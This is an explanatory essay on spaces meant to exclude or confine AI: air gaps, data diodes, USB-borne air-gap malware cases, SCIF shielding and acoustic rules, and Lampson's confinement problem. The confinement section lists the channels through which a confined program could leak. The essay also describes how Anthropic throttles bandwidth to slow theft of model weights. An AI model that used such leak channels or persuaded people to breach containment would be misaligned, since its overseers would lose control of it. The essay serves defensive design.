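# Physical and Digital Spaces Designed to Exclude Powerful AI

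## What it means to keep an AI out of a space

An exclusion zone is a room, a machine, a body of data or a control system that someone wants no AI to observe or act on. Its boundary is whatever separates it from the outside, such as distance, a wall, a missing cable, a switch, software or a rule. A crossing happens whenever something passes the boundary, with or without permission, whether it is a visitor, a memory stick, a radio signal or a file. A meeting room where everyone hands over their phone at the door is an exclusion zone, and so is a set of hospital records that researchers may study only on a supervised computer.

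Governments and companies built most of these arrangements before modern AI, to keep out human spies and thieves. The arrangements may now also have to keep out AI, which can transcribe and search recordings that nobody had time to listen to, and can operate computers and machinery.

People want such zones for several reasons. One is privacy. IBTimes UK's *Data Brokers Can Now Track You to an Abortion Clinic* (2026) describes how data brokers expose facts about a person's health by combining phone location records with other details. Another is secret deliberation, since a cabinet or a jury needs somewhere to try out an argument and drop it. Custodians of medical or tax records want to allow research without losing control of the records. Engineers who hand machinery over to an AI want controls that still work when the AI fails. Mamulashvili, in *The Sanctuary Was the Last Place Left*, adds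 a religious motive, arguing that AI in religious life needs distinct treatment. An essay in The Conversation argues more broadly for "AI-free sanctuaries" on grounds of rights, privacy and cognitive abilities.

### Four promises

A sign reading "no AI in here" leaves open what its author is promising. There are at least four candidates.

- No observation: no AI receives sound, images, text or other data from inside the zone.
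- No action: no AI changes anything inside the zone.
- No inference: no AI works out, from evidence available outside, what happens inside.
- No influence: nobody carries in anything that an AI has shaped.

Security engineers have long distinguished observation from action. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a passive attack as an attempt to learn information from a system without affecting it, and an active attack as an attempt to alter the system or its operation. An AI may be able to do one without the other. It might receive a camera feed from a room where it cannot move anything, or send commands to a valve without getting a reading back.

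Inference is harder to rule out, because it needs no crossing that anyone would recognise as a breach. Shirey's glossary has an entry for a related problem, "aggregation", in which a collection of facts needs a higher classification than any one of them does alone. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a strict version of the opposite condition in 1982, under the name noninterference. Picture a machine with secret inputs H and open inputs L, and an outsider who sees only its open outputs. The machine has noninterference if, for every L and for any two sets of secret inputs H and H′,

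output(L, H) = output(L, H′).

The outsider sees the same thing whatever the secret inputs are, and so learns nothing about them. A meeting room would have this property if everything measurable outside it were the same whether or not the meeting took place. Hardly any real room comes close, because people arrive, lights go on, and calendars show a gap.

The promise of no influence, the least familiar of the four, covers AI influence that people and documents bring into the space. At its strictest, it would bar a briefing note if an AI had drafted one paragraph.

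### Four cases

An air-gapped laptop, which has no wired or wireless connection to any other device, can still contain an AI if its owner downloaded a language model before disconnecting it. The model runs on the laptop's own chips, reads whatever the owner gives it, and can edit files if the owner lets it. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes a model of this sort, which accepts text, images and sound and runs on a consumer laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

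Such models are no longer weak. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best downloadable model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several capability tests, rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Those scores are for the full-precision versions, and the compressed copies that fit on a laptop do somewhat worse. Using data up to August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the practical lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. The gap is smaller when models of any size are included. Since January 2026, the best downloadable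 models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's own index.

A classified network is no longer necessarily free of AI. In May 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names two network types, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 handles secret data and that Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic's Claude was in use on classified networks before the announcement.

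Another example is a meeting whose participants leave their phones on a table in the corridor. If no device picks up what they say, the promise of no observation holds. But the phones' location records still show that they spent two hours side by side. Schneier (2026), in *Another Way Police Are Locating People from Their Smartphones*, describes Webloc, a tool that the company Penlink sells to police. It gathers location data from ordinary weather, gaming, email and religious apps, and an officer can use it to see every phone that was at a given place at a given time. Its records go back 12 months and are updated as often as hourly.

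*Predicting encounter and colocation events in metropolitan areas* (2016) describes a method for inferring from such records who met whom. The method assumes that a person stays within range of the same phone mast for a fixed time before and after each use of the phone, and it counts two people as together when their stays overlap. Earlier researchers had recovered "a reasonable subset" of real face-to-face meetings this way, which is well short of all of them. One mast also covers many strangers, so overlapping stays don't prove that two people met. App data can locate people more precisely, though, and someone who already suspects a meeting needs much less proof.

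The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar use of phone records in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant to find phones that were near the bank around the time of the crime. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Court decided that police conduct a search when they get such records from a third party, and sent the case back for a lower court to assess whether the warrant was reasonable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the vote as 6–3, with Justice Elena Kagan writing that users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The ruling restrains the police, but it does not stop an AI in private hands from drawing conclusions from the same kind of data.

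A promise that no AI will read a document has to hold for as long as the document exists. A writer might keep a paper diary in a drawer for thirty years, in a house without sensors, where no AI can observe it. If a relative then photographs the pages and asks an AI to type them up, that AI will have read every entry by the evening, though nobody broke in. It may be an AI that did not exist when the writer made the promise.

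In the last case, a negotiator rehearses with a chatbot the night before the talks and then walks into a sealed room. No AI can hear the talks or interfere with them, but the promise of no influence has failed because the opening offer, the order of concessions and some of the phrases came from a model. The promise of no inference may also have failed, since whoever runs the chatbot may have a record of the negotiator's plans.

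There is no good count of how often this happens, but AI use at work is widespread in at least one government. The War Department reports that over 1.3 million of its personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the first five months. In a memo that Fortune (2026) quotes, Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". OpenAI lists summarising policy documents and drafting contracting papers among the platform's uses for ChatGPT. This evidence concerns actual and intended use, and doesn't show how far a model changed anyone's mind. Still, an official from that department could hardly be sure that none of the documents they carry had passed through a model.

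The US standards body NIST defines a system's "logical perimeter" to include everyone who receives the system's output "without a reliable human review by an appropriate authority", even people only indirectly connected to the system. By this definition, the chatbot's perimeter extends into the sealed room unless someone competent has reviewed what the negotiator took from the chatbot.

### Exclusion and confinement

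The offline laptop fails as an exclusion zone but may work well for confinement, the reverse of exclusion, which means keeping one particular AI in. Confinement has a longer literature. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer program that hands data to a service program written by somebody else. The service is supposed to do its job without passing anything on to its owner. Wrong answers are evidence that it has done the job badly, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

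Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write something that an outsider later reads. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill, in which it might encode a little extra information. Covert channels are things not meant to carry information, such as the load the service puts on the computer.

A confined program could not leak data if it kept nothing from one use to the next and never called another program. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. Under his less strict rules, the program may call others if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them, and the customer must be able to dictate whatever the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. These rules require a complete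 list of channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could produce one for a system of even moderate complexity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 reply that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

Exclusion has the same difficulty with lists as confinement, plus a second one. Confinement means that a known program on a known machine can send nothing out. Exclusion has to hold against any AI anywhere, including systems that the zone's owner has never heard of, so nobody can test it by examining a particular AI.

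Exclusion is easier than confinement in one respect, however. A confined AI has to be useful, so at least one channel must stay open for its answers. The owner of an exclusion zone wants nothing from the AI, so they can close every channel. Total isolation is impractical for Lampson's service program but a sensible aim for a bare room. The people who use the room make isolation harder, because they have to come and go, and they carry information in their memories.

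### What each boundary requires people to trust

Lampson called a program "trusted" if the customer believes that it will not leak the data or help another program leak it. The customer may be wrong, so a trusted program may still leak. Boundaries differ in how many such beliefs they need and in how easily anyone can check them. The table lists boundaries roughly from the least demanding to the most.

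| Boundary | What people must trust |
| --- | --- |
| Absence of equipment | Nobody has brought in a sensor or a computer, and the search for one missed nothing |
| Physical barrier | The wall or the distance weakens every signal that matters, and the doors stay shut |
| Hardware switch | The maker wired the switch to break the circuit, and somebody has turned it off |
| Software | The code has no serious flaw, and nobody who can change it does so |
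| Rule | Everyone under the rule knows it and keeps it, even unobserved |

The largest drop in strength is between the hardware switch and software. An AI that has gained control of a computer may be able to change its settings, but it cannot close a gap in a wire unless it persuades a person to do so. The order of the last two rows is more arguable, because a rule enforced by a search at the door may well be stronger than carelessly built software. The strong boundaries also depend on rules. A room stays free of equipment only while people obey the rule about phones, so it may be only as strong as that rule. Shirey's glossary classes such measures as "administrative security", which people rather than automated systems carry out. A rule is the only boundary available to the negotiator.

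### Guarantee, assurance and deterrent

Claims that a zone is secure can differ greatly in strength. A guarantee holds regardless of the adversary's abilities, as long as its stated assumptions are true. In 1949, Claude Shannon proved such a guarantee for the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message. Even unlimited computing power does not help an eavesdropper read the message, provided the key stays secret and is never reused. Noninterference is also a guarantee, but only for the outputs that the model's designers thought to include.

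A measured assurance is the result of a test, such as a test of how much a shielded wall weakens a radio signal, and it supports confidence under the conditions of that test. Shirey quotes US guidance that an assurance level is "not a true measure of how secure the system actually is", because actual security is often nearly impossible to know. People disagree about whether such results would hold for an AI far more capable than the people who designed the test.

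A deterrent, such as a fine or a dismissal clause, penalizes crossing a boundary but leaves it possible. The *Chatrie* ruling is partly a deterrent because the location records still exist, but police who obtain them unlawfully risk having them excluded as evidence in court.

The four promises support claims of different strength. "No action" comes closest to a guarantee, at least for a hand-operated valve with no motor or wire, though even that assumes no AI persuades the operator to turn it. "No observation" usually rests on measurement, because designers lack the complete list of channels that Lampson called for. "No inference" would require something like noninterference, which a designer can sometimes prove for a small program but not for a building with a car park. "No influence" can rely on little more than deterrence, because a guard who searches a negotiator's bag for a phone still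 cannot check whether the negotiator remembers a chatbot's advice.

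## Air gaps and the traffic that still crosses them

An AI elsewhere on the internet has no network route for reading an air-gapped computer or sending it commands, however capable the AI is. But people can still carry files to the computer by hand on a USB drive or similar device, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains.

### Cutting a connection and filtering one

Many organisations use a firewall instead of an air gap. A firewall checks each message between two networks against a list of rules, then passes or blocks it. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes firewalls as typically the main protection for operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and door locks. It notes that sites differ considerably in how they control traffic leaving the control network, and suggests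 making outgoing rules as strict as incoming ones. A zone with strict incoming rules and loose outgoing ones might prevent an outside AI from acting in the zone but still let it observe what happens there.

A firewall is software on a working connection, so one wrong rule or one flaw in its code can let in a remote attacker within seconds. An attacker who controls every computer outside an air gap still has no network route in until a person carries something across or plugs in a cable. This is the main reason to use an air gap against an AI that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them.

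The term "air gap" now covers more than physical separation, though. IBM's *What is an air gap?* distinguishes physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and rates the last two as easier to keep up to date but less secure. In a logical air gap, the cables usually stay in place and software keeps the two sides apart. By the strict definition, that is a filtered connection, so a buyer who wants to exclude a capable AI should probably ask which kind of air gap the seller means.

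An owner can also believe in an air gap that doesn't exist. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies, gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside an industrial network, which may be missing from the network diagrams but still form part of the network's edge. Stouffer and colleagues add that engineers' maintenance devices may contain radios or join two networks at once. AI developers can make the same mistake about their own test environments, a problem SANS's *SEC536* covers.

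### One-way links

A data diode is a compromise between a firewall and an air gap. NIST's *Data Diode* defines it as a device "that allows data to travel only in one direction". One common design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. The detector cannot send light back, so changing the settings cannot reverse the flow.

In a file transfer, the receiving computer normally confirms each piece of the file, and the sender resends whatever went missing. A data diode carries data in only one direction, so no confirmation can come back. The sender has to transmit without knowing what arrived, and may have to send everything more than once.

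A one-way link can block outside commands or prevent leaks, depending on its direction. If a waterworks sends its pressure readings out through a diode, an AI outside can see the readings but cannot use the link to change anything at the waterworks. NCSC recommends outbound-only links for industrial sites where possible, which makes sense where an intruder's commands could hurt people. The owner of an archive of secret papers would want an inbound-only link, which lets in new documents without leaking the archive's contents, though a malicious file could still enter and destroy them.

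NCSC also stresses that a diode controls only the direction of data and doesn't examine what passes through. The software that opens an incoming file may have flaws, so for risky content NCSC wants hardware to check the file's structure before the software opens it. A site that installs one diode in each direction has restored two-way communication, along with whatever risks it was trying to avoid.

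### What still has to cross

An air-gapped machine that nobody touched again would be very secure but useless for most purposes. According to an abstract for a talk at SoCal Linux Expo (2026), people usually still have to update the software on such machines, move data in and out, monitor them and work on them, and each of these tasks "slowly reintroduces connectivity".

Software updates are the hardest traffic to refuse because they repair known flaws, but they also let outside code run inside the zone. People carrying in an update can check that it came from the supplier, for instance by verifying its digital signature, but that check doesn't help if someone has tampered with the supplier's own copy. An update might also bring in an AI without anyone intending harm, if the new version of an office program included a language model.

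Data also has to move. A laboratory needs new measurements, a ministry needs incoming reports, and people outside will eventually want the results. Incoming data seems safer than incoming software, but a document can also carry malicious code that exploits a flaw in the program that opens it. Outgoing data is the more obvious danger to secrecy, because a drive that leaves the room with an approved report may also hold unapproved files.

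Spare parts attract less attention, but a replacement circuit board often contains its own chips and software, which a technician cannot inspect by eye. The NCSC tells buyers to ask for a full list of the technologies in a product, because a hidden or undocumented device may change how the network connects to the outside.

Maintenance staff who install parts may bring laptops that were on other networks the day before. Stouffer and colleagues recommend keeping maintenance devices inside the protected environment where possible, and disconnecting anything temporary once the job is done. They also recommend checking the equipment's configuration afterwards, since maintenance can accidentally re-enable a disabled feature.

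### What attackers have used

ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, examined how attackers exploit these crossings by comparing all 17 malware frameworks then publicly known to be able to reach air-gapped networks. A framework here is a malicious program or a set of them working together. ESET drew on the published work of more than ten organisations and some analysis of its own.

To qualify, a framework had to provide a hidden offline channel, two-way or outward-only, between an air-gapped system and the attacker. ESET's researchers argued over this definition before settling on it. It excludes an employee who copies files by hand, a virus that gets in by accident and cannot report back, and a tampered spare part that does its damage silently. ESET found that all 17 frameworks were built for some form of espionage, but requiring a channel to the attacker was likely to select spying tools.

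The definition would have allowed any medium, so the finding about USB drives depends much less on it. ESET reports that all 17 frameworks used USB drives to carry data across the gap, although in one passage of the review it writes "practically all". All 17 frameworks attacked Windows computers. Three are known only from Vault 7, a leaked collection of CIA documents, so ESET had no samples of them.

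Most of the frameworks did not require the attacker to have anyone on site. The attacker first infected an internet-connected computer, usually by a common method such as an email attachment. Malware on that computer then waited for someone to plug in a USB drive. An employee who used the drive on both sides of the gap carried the malware in and, later, the stolen files out, probably unknowingly. A rarer kind of framework used no internet-connected computer, and ESET infers that it relied on an operator or collaborator on site.

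About half of the frameworks could only send information out, so the attacker had to decide beforehand what the malware should look for and could not correct it later. The others could receive orders on a returning drive, though most could carry out only a few simple commands. Attacks through an air gap were therefore slower and clumsier than attacks over the internet, which counts in the air gap's favour. This advantage may be smaller against malware that can make decisions for itself, because it needs fewer orders, but the 17 frameworks provide no evidence about this.

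Academic researchers have shown that information can also cross an air gap as a physical signal, without a USB drive. ESET names Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University as one of the most prolific of these researchers. It mentions alleged uses of such methods in real attacks, but found no case that anyone had publicly analysed and disclosed. ESET advised dealing with USB drives first. It calls removing or disabling USB ports "the ultimate protection", and suggests that organisations that cannot do without USB drives clean each one before use.

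That review is now five years old. The best-documented later case is an attack on a European government by GoldenJackal, an espionage group. It also began with an infected USB drive, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. The attack fits ESET's pattern, but one more case is weak evidence that no attack up to 2026 has used a signal leak. The claim also covered only publicly disclosed attacks, and a government that had suffered or carried out an attack using a signal leak would have good reasons to keep it secret.

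Security companies can also miss malware on air-gapped computers, because ESET and its competitors rely on reports that their products send from customers' computers, and an air-gapped computer sends none. Even when investigators have a copy of a framework, they may not understand how all of it works. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "airgaps"* reproduces an account of Ramsay, one of the 17, which says that ESET could not at first determine how Ramsay's operators got data back from isolated machines. The record is good evidence that USB drives work for attackers, but much weaker evidence that other routes don't.

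### Agent.btz, Stuxnet and GoldenJackal

The malware agent.btz reached the US military in 2008. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote two years later that the infection began when someone put a USB drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Staff trusted such drives and ordinarily used them to move files. The malware then spread through classified and unclassified systems. Discovery seems to have taken months. In response, the Pentagon banned USB drives in November 2008, then partly lifted the ban in 2010. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Some experts attribute agent.btz to Turla, a group with links to Russian intelligence, but ESET notes that others are unconvinced.

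Stuxnet was built for sabotage, and it damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no connection to the internet. The plant trusted its suppliers, and contractors' drives and files offered a way in. The security company Kaspersky later identified five Iranian companies among the first victims, including firms that worked on industrial control systems. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had also helped get an early version inside. A small Belarusian security company found Stuxnet in June 2010 while looking into faults on a customer's computers in Iran. Symantec, another security company, later traced an earlier version back to at least November 2007, which means Stuxnet went undiscovered for at least two and a half years.

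Stuxnet is the most relevant of the three to a promise of no action. It changed how machinery behaved, and it had to do so without outside control because its developers could not count on a connection once it was in the plant. They had built the necessary knowledge of the machinery into the program.

The GoldenJackal case took longer to come to light. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) dates the group's attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus to August 2019 at the latest. The group also attacked a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. The malware again crossed the air gap on USB drives. Lyons reported in The Register that ESET first noticed the unknown malware in May 2022 but could not tell who was behind it. Kaspersky described some of the group's tools a year later, and the resemblance eventually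 helped ESET connect the malware to the embassy attacks. More than five years passed between the first known attack and ESET's public account in October 2024.

These intervals are rough, because a public report may come long after the private discovery, and an attack may have started earlier than anyone knows. At least one interval was longer than five years. According to SecurityWeek, the USBStealer framework dates back to 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. Most frameworks showed no further activity after they were exposed, which suggests that they depended heavily on secrecy. An owner who has seen no sign of trouble for two years therefore has little evidence that the system is uncompromised.

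### Five hundred crossings

A small calculation shows why the number of crossings matters. Suppose each crossing has a chance p of carrying something harmful, and that one crossing has no bearing on the next. Each crossing is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 0.001 and n = 500, which is about ten crossings a week for a year, the risk is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. It would be about 5% with 50 crossings and about 95% with 3,000. To keep the risk below 1% over 500 crossings, the owner would need p to be no more than about one in 50,000.

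These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows p for a real site, and we can't estimate it from ESET's 17 frameworks because there is no matching count of harmless crossings. A crossing that carries malware may also do no harm, because the malware may not run on that machine or may need a second crossing to get the stolen files out.

A more serious problem is that crossings may not be independent. Malware frameworks on an outside computer can infect every drive plugged into it. If the staff of an air-gapped site prepare all their drives on one office computer, the drives will tend to be either all clean or all suspect.

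Suppose a hundred sites each have 500 crossings a year. At 99 of them, the office computer is clean and no drive carries malware. At the hundredth, the computer is infected, and a tenth of the drives that pass through it carry malware. The average p across all the sites is still one in a thousand. But a randomly chosen site now has only about a 1% chance of a harmful crossing, far below the 39% from the formula, while the infected site is practically certain to have one. For a fixed average p, linked crossings mean that fewer sites have harmful crossings, but those sites have more of them.

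This offers limited reassurance because attackers don't choose their victims at random, and the sites that bother with an air gap are often the ones a government most wants to spy on. The owner of such a site should worry about being the one exception in a hundred, and an average over many sites is a poor measure of that risk.

Repeated checking has the same dependence problem. If each scan misses one malicious file in ten, two scans will miss one in a hundred only if their failures are unrelated. A scanner that fails to recognise a new piece of malware on Monday will normally fail again on Tuesday, and a second product may miss it too if both draw on the same published research.

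Reducing n, the number of crossings, has a more predictable effect than improving the scanner. If the crossings are independent, halving them from 500 to 250 lowers the figure from 39% to 22%. If they depend on a common source, fewer crossings help less, and the owner does better to protect the computer where the drives are prepared.

### What isolation costs

When an owner cancels a crossing, somebody has to wait for what it would have carried or work without it. If each update has a 0.1% chance of being a harmful crossing, a site that brings in an update every week has about a 5% chance of a harmful crossing from updates in a year, compared with 0.1% for a site that updates once a year. But the site that updates yearly may run for months with publicly known flaws.

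Over three quarters of the attack frameworks ESET studied took advantage of how Windows handled certain files on USB drives. In the decade before the review, Microsoft had fixed more than ten critical flaws in the handling of one of these file types. Someone has to bring such fixes to an air-gapped computer, quite possibly on a USB drive.

Even after the fix arrives, a factory may have to wait to install it. Stouffer and colleagues explain that an update can stop control software from working properly, so engineers need to test it on a separate system and install it during a planned shutdown. Some plants run almost continuously and have few planned shutdowns. Many use old operating systems that their makers no longer fix. NCSC warns that such obsolete products raise the risk of severe incidents, even from attackers with little skill. An air gap can keep most of those attackers out, but it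 can also make an owner comfortable with keeping machines that could not withstand an attacker who got through.

Isolation slows ordinary work too. IBM acknowledges that physically separate systems take significant effort to update and restore. Staff cannot look something up online or ask a supplier to log in and diagnose a fault. People with deadlines will ask for exceptions, and their requests are often reasonable.

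IC3's *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* notes that industrial networks were traditionally air-gapped, but that operational demands have since connected them to office systems, outside suppliers and cloud services. Stouffer and colleagues recommend keeping industrial and office networks separate, but acknowledge that installation costs and the wish for uniform equipment often make a connection necessary. They also mention support contracts that promise help within 15 minutes through a modem, so a site may have to renegotiate its contract before unplugging the modem.

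Nguyen (2026) observes in *Air-Gapped Security in a Connected World* that modern enterprises break true isolation both intentionally and unintentionally. To make intentional exceptions harder to grant casually, NCSC suggests that sites document what each connection is for, what would happen if an attacker took it over, and which senior person owns the risk. Sites should also open the connection only when needed. These steps don't restore the air gap, but they make someone at the site aware that it is gone.

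AI laboratories have a strong reason to want air gaps, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But a true air gap is impractical for remote research, according to a published summary of *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*, a talk that Anthropic's Ziyad Edher gave at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco (Edher, 2026). Researchers who work remotely need a connection to the computers that train the models, and they need a steady supply of other people's software. *Scalably Securing Third-party Dependencies in Large Codebases* (Edher and Norman, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to control which outside software packages enter its training computers without halting research.

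The laboratory keeps the connection but limits how much data can flow through it. The model's weights take up terabytes, while legitimate traffic needs only megabytes per second. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives the defenders time to notice the theft. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described its first controls of this kind as preliminary. It expected to eventually set limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise largely taken over its systems.

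The method works because the secret is enormous, and few exclusion zones protect anything that large. The same connection would carry the transcript of an hour-long meeting, about 50 kilobytes of text, in a twentieth of a second.

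## Rooms built to keep out listening and recording devices

Limiting a connection's speed does little to keep a conversation secret, so people who want secrecy usually try to ensure that nothing in the room can record what they say. The best-documented rooms of this kind are sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), where US officials and contractors read, store and discuss highly classified intelligence.

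Most SCIFs look like ordinary offices with heavy doors, unusual locks and no personal phones. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, says the private sector has over ten thousand secure areas, including rooms with less strict requirements than SCIFs. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, calls a well-built SCIF "a small fortress, immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques", but the officials who write the rules make more modest claims.

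The basic directive for these rooms is *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, usually known as ICD 705, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Most of the practical detail is in version 1.5 of the *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The Center is part of ODNI and is separate from Britain's NCSC. Version 1.5.1 of the *Technical Specifications* (2021) changed a chapter on spaces for staff from allied countries.

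### From risk assessment to accreditation

Planning a SCIF begins with a risk assessment, ideally before anyone designs the room or orders materials. The accrediting official, the government officer who will approve or reject the room, carries out the assessment with the site's security manager. They consider who might spy on the room, where it is weak, how likely an attack is and how much damage one would do. They also find out who occupies the neighbouring buildings.

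The assessment can loosen or tighten the rules. The official may accept an unusual construction method if it protects at least as well as the standard one, though some parts, such as the tested combination locks, have no substitute. Guards, fences and controlled entrances can justify lighter construction because they improve the chance of catching intruders before they reach the room. Outside the US, every SCIF must have at least one such outer layer.

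Agencies need a waiver even to exceed the standard. AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence communications, argues that without a proper risk assessment nobody checks whether the threat justifies the spending. At a meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where US officials and companies discuss industrial security, an industry member warned that a new government tool for assessing signal leaks tended to rate every case "high risk", which would make it no help in deciding where to spend money.

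The official must approve a separate security plan for construction before anyone awards the contract. A builder could hide a sensor in a wall, and later rules about phones would not keep it out. The Center wants American companies to do the work, preferably with American citizens, and suggests identity checks and random searches at the site. Abroad, trained technicians watch workers who lack security clearance. In countries where the technical threat is high, the technicians watch them even when they are building only the public areas next door.

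The official, or someone the official appoints, inspects the finished room before accrediting it. Companies told NISPPAC that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. Once accredited, the room must have an official inspection at least every five years, and its security officer must inspect it every year. Only government-sponsored teams may search for hidden surveillance devices. If conditions become unsatisfactory, the official can suspend the accreditation, and staff must close the room and move its secrets to another SCIF.

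The Center also warns that manufacturers' advertisements for ready-made SCIFs "may not be accurate". Accreditation applies to a particular room in a particular place, and the manufacturer cannot know in advance who will occupy the neighboring offices.

### Walls rated by human hearing

The standard SCIF wall is more like an office partition than a vault wall. Builders attach three layers of plasterboard to metal or wooden studs, one on the outside and two on the inside, fill the gap with sound-absorbing material, and seal the top and bottom. The wall runs from the true floor to the true ceiling so that voices cannot travel over it above the ceiling tiles. If staff store classified material outside safes and the site has no outer layers of security, the wall also needs metal mesh or plywood.

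The Center rates these walls by Sound Transmission Class, which is roughly how many decibels of sound a wall blocks at speech frequencies. An ordinary SCIF needs a rating of 45, so people outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Rooms with amplified speech, such as videoconference rooms, need a rating of 50, at which even loud singing or brass music is faint or inaudible outside.

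These descriptions apply to a person listening with "the unaided human ear". The Center adds that its acoustic rules are "not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception". The rules keep a colleague in the corridor from overhearing, but they leave a serious gap for anyone trying to exclude AI, because they don't show what a sensitive microphone would pick up or how many words an AI could recover from the recording.

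Inspectors can test a wall with instruments by placing a loudspeaker six feet from it and measuring the sound at several points, including doors and vents. They can also just listen, if the official approves. Tessa Dutko, a policy officer at the Center, told NISPPAC (2025) that tests were often of the "can you hear me?" type. After a research project on weaknesses in SCIF walls, the Center planned to make instruments compulsory, with a new standard due around spring 2026. Instruments would make the results more reliable, but unless the Center also changed the threshold, a pass would be little evidence that a wall keeps out machine listeners.

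If a wall lets too much sound through, the room's owners may mask voices with noise from speakers near the doors, vents and walls. They adjust the volume until someone listening outside cannot make out the conversation. Because the masking equipment could itself record conversations, the Center requires owners to disable any recording function and bans noise generators that contain a radio receiver.

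### Decibels and radio shielding

Radio signals pass through plasterboard easily, so keeping them in or out takes metal. Engineers express the strength of a shield as attenuation in decibels (dB). An attenuation of A dB divides a signal's power by

10^(A/10).

A 40 dB shield reduces a signal's power by a factor of 10,000, and a 100 dB shield reduces it by a factor of ten billion, so the second lets through a millionth as much power as the first.

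A phone transmitting at 0.2 watts would put about 20 millionths of a watt through a 40 dB shield and about 20 trillionths through a 100 dB shield, so some signal escapes in both cases. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a 40 dB shield weakens it as much as moving 100 times further away. A receiver 10 metres from a room with a 40 dB shield gets about as much power as one a kilometre away would get with no shield.

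A single leak can undo most of a wall's attenuation. If a wall attenuates by 100 dB but one ten-thousandth of the power escapes along an untreated pipe, the room's overall attenuation is only about 40 dB, and a thicker wall would not improve it.

Contractors cite two shielding figures, 40 dB and 100 dB, for different standards. DAVIS Construction (2025) tells clients that "new ICD 705 guidelines" require at least 40 dB from 10 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The 100 dB figure usually refers to NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification for shielded rooms.

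The official text doesn't support the 40 dB claim. In version 1.5, the Center's rule on radio protection for walls gives no decibel figure. If a SCIF uses electronic equipment and doesn't already weaken radio signals enough, the rule requires protection when a certified specialist in signal leakage directs it. In Compliance Magazine likewise reports that ICD 705 sets no specific performance requirement, whereas NSA 94-106 does. DAVIS may have been describing a draft or one agency's requirements. The Navy, for example, has gone further than the general rule. Slides from its construction command, NAVFAC (2024), list a January 2023 directive that makes radio countermeasures mandatory in all new Navy SCIFs.

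Builders and buyers often assume that a room built to ICD 705 will achieve the performance of NSA 94-106, a misconception described in In Compliance Magazine's *An RF Shielding Performance Guide to ICS/ICD 705 and NSA 94-106 Design*. Under ICD 705, most pipes and ducts pass through the shielding untreated, and leaks of this kind limit how well the whole room is shielded.

Testing would show whether a particular room leaks signals, but agencies don't always test. A CIA official told the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) in 2025 that the agency does not do its own tests for signal leaks because its resources are limited. It accredits rooms without a test if companies build them to its standards, and it prefers that companies not pay for tests themselves. This saves money, but the agency must then rely on the design and on the builders having followed it.

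### The 2028 deadline

In January 2025, the Center's director issued a memo on SCIFs that did not meet the current standard. According to Dutko, agencies had to complete an improvement plan for each of these rooms by the end of 2025 and carry it out by the end of 2028. Fisher attributes the memo to the Director of National Intelligence, to whom the Center reports.

Dutko estimated that at least half of SCIFs were built under older rules. Their accreditation meant that they had once met rules that the Center no longer considered good enough.

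Companies struggled to find out what they had to do. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) wrote in October that shielding now had to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors, so many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, would need to be completely rebuilt. But Dutko had described the main revisions as drafts five months earlier, and in March 2026 companies were still waiting for one of them. INSA, an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, complained that the government had not explained the updated requirements clearly and had imposed significant costs on companies with working, accredited rooms.

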